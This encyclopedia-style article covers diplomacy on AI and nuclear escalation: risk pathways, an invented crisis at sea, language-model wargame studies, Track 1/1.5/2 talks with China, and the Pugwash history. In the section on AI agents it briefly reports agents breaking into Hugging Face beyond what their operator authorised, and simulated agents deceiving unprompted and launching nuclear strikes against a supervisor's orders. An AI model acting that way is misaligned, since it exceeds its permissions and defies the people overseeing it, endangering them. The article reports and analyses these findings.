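# Official, Semi-official and Unofficial Diplomacy on AI and Nuclear Escalation

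## How AI could push a nuclear crisis towards war

In diplomacy on AI and nuclear escalation, nuclear-armed states, or experts from those states, discuss how military uses of artificial intelligence could start a crisis between them or make one worse. The talks take place between governments (Track 1), in mixed meetings that officials attend without speaking for their state (Track 1.5), and among scholars, former officials and retired officers (Track 2). Exchanges between the United States and China, which began unofficially in 2019, are the main case. Russia, India, Pakistan and several multilateral forums are also involved.

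Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A government can escalate on purpose, by accident, or because it has misread the other side. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or suggests actions for a commander, who still makes the decision.

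Russia and the United States hold around 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 stockpiled nuclear warheads, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By its estimate, Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile in January 2026, which leaves the United States with roughly 3,700. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has about 620 warheads and keeps the great majority in storage, though it may have deployed up to 34. These are outside estimates, and they have become harder to check since February 2026, when the New START treaty expired and Russia and the United States no longer had each other's declarations under it.

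AI already has some role in nuclear command and control. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that it mainly supports maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for launch authority, targeting or crisis decision support. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm. If the assumption is right, the more immediate danger comes from AI in conventional forces, intelligence work and computer networks, where its errors can indirectly affect nuclear decisions.

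### The main pathways

Speed is the risk that experts on all sides raise most readily. Software that merges sensor data and proposes targets shortens the time between a detection and an order. An officer who once had ten minutes to check a warning against a second sensor may now have two. The officer could then mistake a false alarm for a real attack, and their side could fire or raise its alert level before the correction arrives. Qi (2026), of Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that fighting could become too fast for human commanders to keep up, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is difficult to contain. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that time is short in nuclear crises even without AI. In principle, commanders could use the minutes that software saves to check warnings. Chinese and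 European experts who met four times in 2024 and 2025 wanted something similar. *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), from CISS, the Tsinghua University centre that co-hosted the meetings, recommends slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages.

A machine assessment can also be wrong. Thin or biased training data, data poisoning and spoofed sensor inputs can all cause a system to report a false result with high confidence. The people who receive it may trust it over other evidence, a habit known as automation bias. A state could then mistake an exercise for preparation for an attack and mobilise. Faulty software can contribute to a nuclear crisis even if it is not part of a nuclear weapons system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* gives the examples of image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and language models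 that staff use for mission analysis. Either can amplify other inputs that shape a nuclear decision.

An uncrewed ship, aircraft or submarine could escalate a crisis through a physical act, if a navigation fault, a jammed radio link or a targeting error leads it to ram something or open fire. The other side sees the collision or the shots but not the fault, so it assumes that somebody gave an order and strikes back at the ship or base that controls the vehicle. An uncrewed vessel that has lost its link can't radio the other side to explain the mistake, as a captain could.

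Cyber intrusions can push a crisis towards war when the defender misreads their purpose. AI tools can help an intruder find weaknesses and move faster through a network, which may carry early-warning data or military orders. Even if the intruder only wants intelligence, the defender may believe it is trying to blind sensors or cut communications ahead of a strike. The defender may then disperse missiles, loosen control over launch authority, or act while its orders can still get through. An intruder can also plant false data, which can lead to wrong assessments.

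Surveillance is the pathway most directly linked to nuclear forces. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, and states protect that ability by hiding missiles on mobile launchers and submarines. Qi argues that AI-enabled reconnaissance could lead the stronger side to think it can find and destroy these forces, while the weaker side faces a choice between using its weapons and losing them. This argument applies more strongly to China than to Russia because China's arsenal is smaller. The tracking could add to the danger even if it doesn't work. Finding a launcher once is much easier than destroying every launcher at the same moment, but a government that merely suspects its rival can destroy them all has a reason to put more weapons on alert, and the rival may take that for preparation to strike first.

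AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, are the newest worry. An agent may pursue its goal in ways its operator never authorised, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A defence ministry that suffered such an intrusion might trace it to a network in a rival country, conclude that the rival government had ordered it, and retaliate. There is little experimental evidence for this military scenario. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 language models in which simulated agents deceived without being told to and, in some runs, launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. These results are evidence that instructions alone are a weak restraint in a text-based game, but they provide little evidence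 about whether an agent could gain access to a weapon.

### A crisis at sea

One incident can involve several pathways. The example below is invented, but it starts from a scenario that the experts in the CISS dialogues discussed, in which a decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel.

- 02:00. A destroyer from state A patrols a disputed strait. Its decision-support system labels a fishing boat from state B, running without lights, as a missile boat. The training data contained few boats of this type at night.
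- 02:03. The system recommends sending an uncrewed vessel to block the boat. The watch officer has seen it give good advice for weeks and agrees.
- 02:07. The uncrewed vessel misjudges a turn and rams the boat, which begins to sink. State B's coastal command hears the distress call and sees a military craft from state A at the spot.
- 02:11. A patrol aircraft from state B locks its radar on the destroyer. The display still shows a missile boat, so the lock looks like the second half of a planned attack. A missile would arrive in under two minutes. The captain shoots the aircraft down.
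- 02:20. State B expects more strikes and moves its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. Some of those launchers can carry nuclear warheads.
- 02:26. Image-analysis software in state A flags the movement as possible launch preparation.
- 02:30. Both leaders receive their first full briefing. Each hears that the other side has started a war.

A person approved every use of force in this scenario, and no AI was connected to a nuclear weapon. At 02:08, state A could have told state B that the collision was an accident if it had known whom to call, but state B would have had no reason to believe it.

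### What simulations have found

Researchers cannot observe a nuclear war between states, so they use wargames, in which players make decisions for opposing sides in a scenario. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as the players. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they tested five models, each running eight "nation agents" through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 available actions. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. Nuclear strikes occurred, but rarely.

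The experiment that drew most attention came two years later. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the early Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". An accident rule raised some nuclear-level actions by one to three rungs, with a probability of 5 to 15 per cent, and only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was unintended.

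At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The rates for individual models were lower:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder, while Gemini's was deliberate. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

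Other accounts of the same study give different figures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 per cent figure to threats. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent for tactical use, which is close to the average of the three rates in the table. Payne reports two separate figures of 95 per cent, one for games with tactical use and one for games with nuclear signalling by both sides.

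Researchers disagree about how much of this escalation came from the models and how much from the game. Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more escalatory action on a given turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game, so the rules penalised restraint. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a smaller game in which AI players wrote their own moves and set their own aims. The two nuclear-armed sides found ways out of the crisis, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the designers gave that side an explicit goal, to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that game objectives drive the escalation, whereas Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie,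 in an essay for War on the Rocks, point to training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson concede that a few runs of three cases cannot decide between these explanations. Even so, their result makes the 95 per cent figure a poor guide to how such models would behave under other rules.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is a larger and more controlled test that uses multiple-choice questions instead of a game. It put questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent. These results appear far less escalatory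 than those of Payne's tournament, but part of the difference comes from counting nuclear use per answer rather than per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, so a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to at least one use in nearly half of all games, if the decisions were independent.

For a commander, the models' inconsistency is more troubling. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but differences between languages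 are harder to justify. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A staff officer who asks once, in one language, cannot see this variation.

Fewer studies compare models with human players. In an earlier wargame of a US–China crisis, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students at American universities in four simulations, including a US–China–Taiwan crisis and a dispute over the Arctic. Models and students made the same choice in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, depending on the model, but in only 16 to 33 per cent of second-round decisions. The models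 did little better in the second round than random picking, which would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time because each decision offered three to six options. Both the students' and the models' choices became more severe from one round to the next, so rising severity is not peculiar to models, at least in exercises of this kind. But the human players were students choosing from a menu, so their decisions are weak evidence of what an experienced commander would do.

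### Why a simulation is not a command system

In most of these experiments, the model makes the decision or its recommendation is final. In a real crisis, an AI output would pass through analysts, staff officers and commanders before it reached a head of government, and each of them could discount it, soften it or give it too much weight. None of the experiments above measured this process, which is where automation bias would cause harm. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) put NATO defence attachés in a five-turn game covering about 24 hours of crisis, but they faced an AI-powered Russian opponent and had no AI adviser whose judgement they had to accept or reject.

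The models tested also differ from military systems. Jensen and colleagues tested general models through commercial services, in English, with no option to consult an ally, signal privately or ask for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might behave quite differently. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because such decision-support systems are classified and partly still to come, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) observes. Language-model games also leave out most of the pathways, including tracking submarines, jamming radio links and breaking into warning networks. According to the Arms Control Association, no existing model or simulation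 captures the whole of nuclear command and control in a real crisis.

Wargames have affected nuclear policy, mostly through their effect on the people who played them. The European Leadership Network cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped shift US policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled once it began.

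## Who takes part in official, semi-official and unofficial talks

In the invented crisis at sea, state A needed to explain an accident and had nobody to call. Only governments can assign an officer to answer such a call. But scholars, retired commanders and serving officials speaking in a personal capacity can work out beforehand what that officer would need to hear, even while their governments refuse to discuss the subject.

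### Where the terms come from

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat who specialised in the Middle East, introduced the phrase "track two" in 1981. According to Wheeler (2014) in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Montville wanted a way around the formal, bureaucratic process for settling the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. He and William Davidson, the president of an institute for psychiatry and foreign affairs, set out the idea in a magazine article, "Foreign Policy According to Freud". They drew on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's argument that clashing interests and ideologies usually cause international conflicts, but psychological barriers prolong them by making it hard for either side to change or to notice change in the other. They thought informal meetings could lower those barriers.

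Their hopeful definition, which Montville quotes in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), described unofficial contact as "always open-minded, often altruistic" and reliant on people's capacity to respond to goodwill and reason. By 1987 Montville had a more practical definition, in which unofficial participants help leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and without bargaining for advantage. He added that such talks are no substitute for official ones. The 1987 definition is closer to what happens in nuclear talks, where, as Wheeler notes, people arrive with mixed motives and often want to advance their own views.

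Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, doubts that any definition of Track 2 can cover every case. No two dialogues are alike, and participants range from people far from government to officials acting in a private capacity, so Track 2 can't be defined by a typical meeting or a list of typical participants. It is also not always a prelude to negotiation, since some dialogues run alongside official talks or offer an alternative to them. Jones also regrets the use of the word "diplomacy", which he reserves for the work of people who officially represent their countries. The United States has protected that role by law since 1799, when Congress passed the Logan Act after a Dr Logan had gone to Paris on his own to discuss relations with France. The act forbids unauthorised citizens from dealing with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United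 States.

The line between Tracks 1.5 and 2 is even less clear, so a meeting's list of participants is more informative than its label. People define the two terms differently, as Santoro (2022) notes in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) allows no government participation in Track 2, whereas Tracci (2019), in *Outsourcing Diplomacy*, includes officials who act unofficially. Wheeler finds no fixed rule and says that people sometimes still call a meeting Track 2 when a few officials attend. The main US–China nuclear dialogue, which met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, was first called Track 2 and became known as Track 1.5 as more officials attended.

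### How the tracks differ

Most unofficial meetings follow the Chatham House Rule: participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The main differences between the tracks are these:

| | Track 1 | Track 1.5 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Leaders, diplomats, serving officers | Serving officials and officers, with scholars and former officials | Scholars, former officials, retired officers, company staff |
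| In what capacity | They represent the state and follow its instructions | Officials attend in a private capacity; the others speak for themselves | All speak for themselves |
| Who pays | Governments | Governments or foundations, usually through a think tank | Foundations or governments |
| Secrecy | Governments choose, from a public readout to a secret backchannel | Closed doors, no quoting by name, sometimes an agreed news release | Closed doors and the Chatham House Rule |
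| Does it bind a state? | Yes, if the governments make a commitment | No | No |
| What comes out | Agreements, procedures, contact points, readouts | A sense of official thinking, possible agendas for Track 1, summaries | Ideas, draft texts, shared vocabulary, joint studies |
| How it fails | Governments suspend it over another dispute, or arrive with different agendas | Officials recite set positions, or a government uses it to avoid Track 1 | No official takes up the ideas |

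Secret talks are still official when the participants represent their governments. Under Wheeler's classification, Henry Kissinger's secret trips to Beijing in the early 1970s were Track 1 because he went on behalf of his government. An article in Canadian Government Executive makes the same distinction between backchannels and Track 2. People in a backchannel may meet quietly, but they follow instructions. Track 2 participants have no instructions and should never act as though they do.

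Official talks can commit a state, but governments also break them off in protest over unrelated disputes. The Chinese and American defence ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues in 2008. The retired Chinese major general Yao Yunzhu recalls in *Taking Stock* (Roberts, ed., 2020) that a dispute over US arms sales to Taiwan stopped a planned follow-up that year. Poor preparation can also ruin a meeting. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official Ryan Hass calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue with China "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the result.

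The chief advantage of unofficial talks is deniability. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, says in the same podcast that participants explore ideas and leave policies to governments, which keep "total deniability" about the outcome. A scholar can suggest a limit on some weapon that no diplomat could mention without seeming to offer it. If the other side reacts badly, the scholar's government has no offer to withdraw. But neither government can rely on what it hears. Track 1.5 talks give less protection, because everyone in the room knows where an official works and may take a private remark as a hint from the ministry.

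Edelman also points out that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of one problem. Outsiders do, and their work is cheap. According to Roberts, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, spent about $5 million on the nuclear dialogue over 15 years, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. But relying on one sponsor was a weakness, and the dialogue ended when the agency withdrew its support.

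Regular semi-official (Track 1.5) talks can also give a government an excuse to avoid official (Track 1) ones. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes a Track 1.5 dialogue that the Americans had wanted to lead to official talks. After repeated American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began to argue that the success of the Track 1.5 dialogue made them unnecessary.

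### How a Track 2 meeting works

A convener, usually a think tank or university, organizes a meeting with the help of a partner institution on the other side. They look for funding, and its source matters because participants may suspect that the funder is steering the talks. The article in Canadian Government Executive advises conveners to refuse money with conditions attached and to disclose their funders to everyone.

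Retired senior officials are attractive participants because ministries know them and will listen to them, but they are few and tend to think alike. People close to government can pass ideas on but may have few new ones, while independent people may have better ideas but lack the trust of anyone in office. Practitioners call this the autonomy dilemma. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observe that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or company staff. Such a group can discuss how a navy should respond to a software fault without including anyone who knows how the software detects faults.

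The two sides then agree an agenda. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies two risks in talks on advanced AI. Participants may spread know-how, because a technique that makes a system easier to control can also make it more useful to a rival. They may also reveal how capable their country's systems are, for instance by discussing where its companies invest. Guest and Williams recommend less risky subjects, such as lessons from regulation, frameworks for testing models, possible "red lines" and how accidents could happen. Their list mainly concerns civilian governance of AI, and fewer technical details are safe to discuss when the subject is military systems.

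Governments may be involved before a meeting begins. According to Santoro and Gromoll, organisers of the US–China nuclear dialogue consulted the State and Defense departments about timing, substance and the messages Washington wanted to convey. Wheeler reports that Chinese participants told American colleagues they held their own coordination sessions. These were preparations for Track 1.5 meetings, but Track 2 conveners who want officials to read their results also have reason to ask those officials what they need.

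The meeting usually lasts two or three days. The organisers remind participants that they speak for themselves and may not be quoted by name. Participants present papers and take questions in a full session, then break into smaller groups or play through a crisis in a tabletop exercise. Santoro and Gromoll found that small groups and role-play made Chinese participants speak more freely. The main method Jones describes is the problem-solving workshop, in which a facilitator treats all participants as equals, whatever the balance of power between their countries. The facilitator steers them away from official positions towards the causes of the dispute, and then towards possible remedies. Santoro found that participants in US–China dialogues spent most of their time explaining positions and little of it solving problems, so he recommends that the co-chairs take firmer control.

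Language limits what participants can learn from one another. Most American participants speak no Chinese, and many Chinese participants find it hard to follow long, technical discussions of nuclear issues in English. Wheeler writes that interpreters are expensive and normally work only in the organised sessions, so conversations over dinner favour those with the best English. These conversations matter because participants use them to clarify what they said in the sessions.

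At the end of a meeting, the organisers may agree a short news release or publish a summary that names no speakers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation, held a US–China workshop in 2025 on "fail-safe" measures, which reduce the risk of unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The summary (NTI, 2026) includes a proposal typical of Track 2 talks, that whichever country has the closer relationship with another nuclear-armed state should lead the unofficial approach to it. Officials in Washington and Beijing can adopt, adapt or ignore the proposal.

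Participants then brief their governments in private, and can report that several people on the other side seemed open to an idea without naming them. Much of what they learn gets lost at this stage. Wheeler found that no American institution, inside or outside government, kept track of all the unofficial nuclear talks with China, and participants complained to him that one round seldom built on the last. Officials are also wary of ideas from outside government, partly because they fear losing control of an issue. A proposal has the best chance when a government is already looking for a new approach. The best-known success is the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. According to Montville, a Norwegian scholar began the contacts unofficially, and they became a government negotiation before the accords were reached.

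### Why the categories blur with China

An American professor at a Track 2 meeting usually works for a university or a private institute, while a Chinese counterpart may work for an academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or an institute with ties to a ministry. Wheeler writes that all the Chinese institutions in these nuclear talks were affiliated in some way with national security organisations. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) shows how hard they are to classify. When it opened in 2001, China's state news agency called it the country's first non-governmental organisation for disarmament. A vice premier at the opening ceremony described the association as a means of conveying China's "principled stance and policy" to the world. Santoro and Gromoll list it as an affiliate of the Foreign Ministry. According to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa,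 Glosserman and Santoro, 2015), military officers on leave or retired from active duty created the other main Chinese host of the nuclear dialogue, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies.

The labels have not become clearer since. In July 2026 CACDA, NTI and China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center hosted what NTI (2026) calls a "Track II" dialogue on nuclear security. They met near Beijing in a building that the state centre operates. By a strict definition, the participation of the centre's serving staff would make it Track 1.5.

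Some Chinese participants carry messages from their government. After no officers from the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, came to the 2019 meeting in Hawaii, the Chinese side let the Americans know that the PLA would take part again when the dialogue resumed, an assurance that a private scholar could not give on personal authority. But Chinese participants do more than relay messages. From the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans, and some told them which questions were under debate in Beijing. An American listener therefore has to judge whether a remark is a personal opinion, an institute's view or a message from the government. Hearing the same people over several years helps, as does noticing when they all start using the same phrase. Outsiders still cannot be certain because, as Wheeler concedes, they do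 not know how far the Communist Party directs what participants say.

The American side also has official ties. A Pentagon agency paid for the main nuclear dialogue, and US officials helped to shape its messages. But American participants openly contradict their government and one another, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised US nuclear policy, runs its own meetings with Chinese experts. China has far less open debate, so Americans have less to check a Chinese colleague's statements against.

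### The objection that the talks are unequal

Critics argue that Beijing gains more from these meetings than Washington does. Americans explain their nuclear policy at length, while Chinese participants avoid questions about operations and force plans. The delegations can also differ in size. The report of the *7th Annual U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue*, held in Hawaii in 2012, records eight Chinese participants and 25 Americans. Some American policymakers also complain that the United States has to make concessions just to get a meeting.

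Santoro and Gromoll accept that Americans disclosed more, but reply that most of it was already in published US documents, so the meetings mainly gave Americans a chance to correct misreadings of those documents. China publishes much less, so even a small disclosure from a well-placed Chinese participant could be worth more to Washington. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about information, though both were regular participants and one helped to organise the dialogue.

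Critics can also object that independent American scholars face people who answer to the Chinese state. The defence is that the talks are useful because these people have access to decision-makers. An independent Chinese academic might speak more freely but would know less about the PLA's concerns and could not take an American proposal to a general. Yao recalls that the Chinese host of the Beijing meetings arranged for American participants to meet senior PLA officers and the diplomat Dai Bingguo.

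Access does not guarantee influence, however. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly favoured official nuclear talks, and one of them told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". Santoro considers it impossible to establish whether the dialogues moved either government closer to official talks. Access is therefore easier to justify as a way to learn Beijing's views than as a way to change them.

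### One proposal on all three tracks

Suppose somebody proposes a rule to prevent the crisis at sea. Under the rule, if a state's uncrewed vessel malfunctions near the other side's ships, the state must notify the other side within ten minutes and give the vessel's position and course, whether it is armed, and the cause of the fault. The rule and the meetings below are invented.

A Track 2 group can test whether the rule would work. Its members include a retired admiral, a lawyer and an engineer who builds control software. The engineer asks what counts as a malfunction. If the rule covers only a lost radio link or broken equipment, it misses the collision in the example, where the vessel was working but misjudged a turn. So the group changes the trigger to any dangerous movement that the operator did not intend. It then checks the deadline against the crisis. The collision happened at 02:07,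 so a notice would have been due by 02:17, six minutes after the captain shot down the patrol aircraft. The members cut the deadline from ten minutes to two and draft a standard radio message. They cannot find out how often either navy's vessels fail, or whether a watch officer would be allowed to send the message.

In a Track 1.5 meeting, serving officers can help with the second question. One says, in a private capacity, that an operator would need permission from fleet headquarters to admit a fault, which takes at least a quarter of an hour. Another objects to naming the cause, because a rival who learns that jamming confused the vessel will jam the next one. A diplomat warns that the ministry would reject any wording that seemed to recognise the other side's claim to disputed waters. The group drops the cause from the message, adds that a notice has no effect on territorial claims, and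 suggests that headquarters give watch officers permission in advance. The group can borrow from notifications of missile launches, which the US–China nuclear dialogue also took up. The officers write memos when they get home, but none of them can promise that their navy will send any notices, and either government can say that it never proposed the idea.

In Track 1 talks, the governments can turn the draft into a commitment. They decide whether it covers underwater vehicles, whose positions might reveal submarine operations. They name the offices that will receive notices, choose the languages, order commanders to comply and test the link in a drill. They can also spend a year arguing about which waters the rule covers, or suspend the talks over an arms sale when the text is nearly finished. Even a signed agreement cannot stop a state that rammed a boat on purpose from sending the same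 message as a state whose software had failed, and the officer who received it would have a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

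## What earlier nuclear dialogues show about unofficial talks

The last example, in which a notification rule passed from scholars to negotiators, was hypothetical. The influence of real ideas is harder to trace. Supporters of unofficial talks usually cite the American and Soviet scientists who discussed missile defence for years before their governments limited it by treaty in 1972. Sceptics can cite the main US–China nuclear dialogue, which ran for 15 years without producing the official talks that Washington wanted.

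### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the academies

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. The Dartmouth Conferences, which started in 1960 at an American college, included only Americans and Soviets but drew writers, scholars and business leaders as well as scientists. In the early 1980s, the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) began regular arms control talks with the Soviet academy. CISAC added a series with Chinese participants in 1988, which was still running in 2020, according to Yao Yunzhu's chapter in the volume that Roberts edited.

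*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) draws on Voorhees, a historian of the Dartmouth meetings, to separate direct influence on state policy from indirect influence. Influence is direct when a negotiator adopts a scientist's draft clause, and indirect, and much harder to trace, when years of meetings change what officials consider reasonable. Most of what Dartmouth may have achieved is indirect. It kept well-connected Americans and Soviets in touch when official relations were poor, but historians don't usually credit it with a particular arms treaty.

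Pugwash has stronger claims to influence, though the evidence is firmer for some than for others. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record seismic activity and so reveal secret nuclear tests. British Pugwash (2025) credits the meeting with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Seismic instruments are mainly useful for detecting underground tests, which remained legal, so the black boxes would have done little to verify the treaty. The scientists may still have influenced it indirectly, by helping to make a ban look feasible.

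### The case against missile defence

The best-documented claim concerns anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying one around Moscow in 1962–63 and built 64 interceptors, according to the physicist von Hippel (2025). The United States responded by putting several warheads on each missile, adding thousands to its arsenal.

This response illustrates the scientists' argument. A defender can stop only as many warheads as it has working interceptors, so the attacker adds warheads until some would get through. The defender then builds more interceptors, and the cycle repeats. Both sides end up with more weapons and neither is safer. Defences can also make a crisis more dangerous, because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike. Each side then has more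 reason to fear that the other will strike first.

Von Hippel (1989) recounts in *Arms Control Physics* that American scientists put the arms-race argument against missile defences to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. The proposal ran against Soviet thinking at the time, and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov defended missile defences that year at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Much of the discussion then took place in a smaller body, the Soviet-American Disarmament Group, which met after Pugwash conferences between 1961 and 1975. Von Hippel writes that the Americans there convinced the Soviet scientists that missile defences would be counterproductive.

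In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed two defended sites per country, with up to 100 interceptors at each. That September Millionshchikov, who had defended ABM systems in 1964 and by then headed the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In it he listed the treaty among six international agreements that he credited to Pugwash proposals.

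This is good evidence that a well-placed scientist changed his position, but weaker evidence that he changed his government's. A review published by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, calls Millionshchikov's report particularly valuable but notes that he was trying to justify continued state support for his group. That gave him a reason to exaggerate, and six agreements in 15 years is a lot to claim. Von Hippel isn't a neutral witness either, since he took part in later talks between American and Soviet scientists.

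The timing also complicates the claim that unofficial talks changed Soviet thinking. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at their summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, three years after American scientists had first raised it with their Soviet colleagues. By then Soviet leaders were also hearing the argument through official channels. The United States was starting to build its own system too, and Soviet leaders may have come to favour limits simply to stop it.

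The American decision also had causes outside the meetings. According to von Hippel, Johnson approved a national system in 1967 under pressure from Richard Nixon, who had made an alleged gap in missile defences a campaign issue. The army then chose to place the interceptors, with nuclear warheads of up to five megatons, in the suburbs of big cities. Congress started listening to the scientists who had criticised the system only after residents protested, and eventually turned against it as too easy to neutralise.

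Scientists in the two countries therefore gained political influence in different ways. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* notes that scientists and scholars in the West had less political power than grass-roots movements. Soviet scientists could not rely on suburban voters, but a few senior academicians worked closely with the state and could take an argument directly to officials.

Scholars differ over how much the meetings mattered. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig examined their link to the ABM Treaty in *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996). His later article, based on previously neglected sources, finds that Pugwash mattered as a forum for communication but had clear limits (Kubbig 1998). *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson 2019) is more favourable and finds relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in enabling both the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty.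 Rubinson also points out that the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complex structure still hamper research. The evidence supports the claim that the meetings gave influential Soviet scientists an argument they could check with their own calculations, years before official negotiations began in 1969, but it does not show that the ABM Treaty would have failed without them.

### The US–China dialogue begins

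China and the United States had no comparable official negotiations for unofficial talks to influence. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to proceed. Exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories began in 1996 and ended two years later amid American allegations of spying. In 2002 Bates Gill, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, held an informal roundtable on nuclear issues in Beijing. It went well enough that participants lobbied the US government to support regular meetings. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, later said he wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other.

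The first meeting took place in Beijing in April 2004 with 29 participants. A parallel series in Hawaii began in 2005, and each series eventually met 11 times. Yao describes the Hawaii meetings as more academic, with more time for concepts and scenarios. The Beijing meetings grew to more than 80 people. Chinese participants included staff officers, arms control diplomats, nuclear weapons scientists and commerce ministry officials. The Americans included serving officials and former commanders of US nuclear and Pacific forces.

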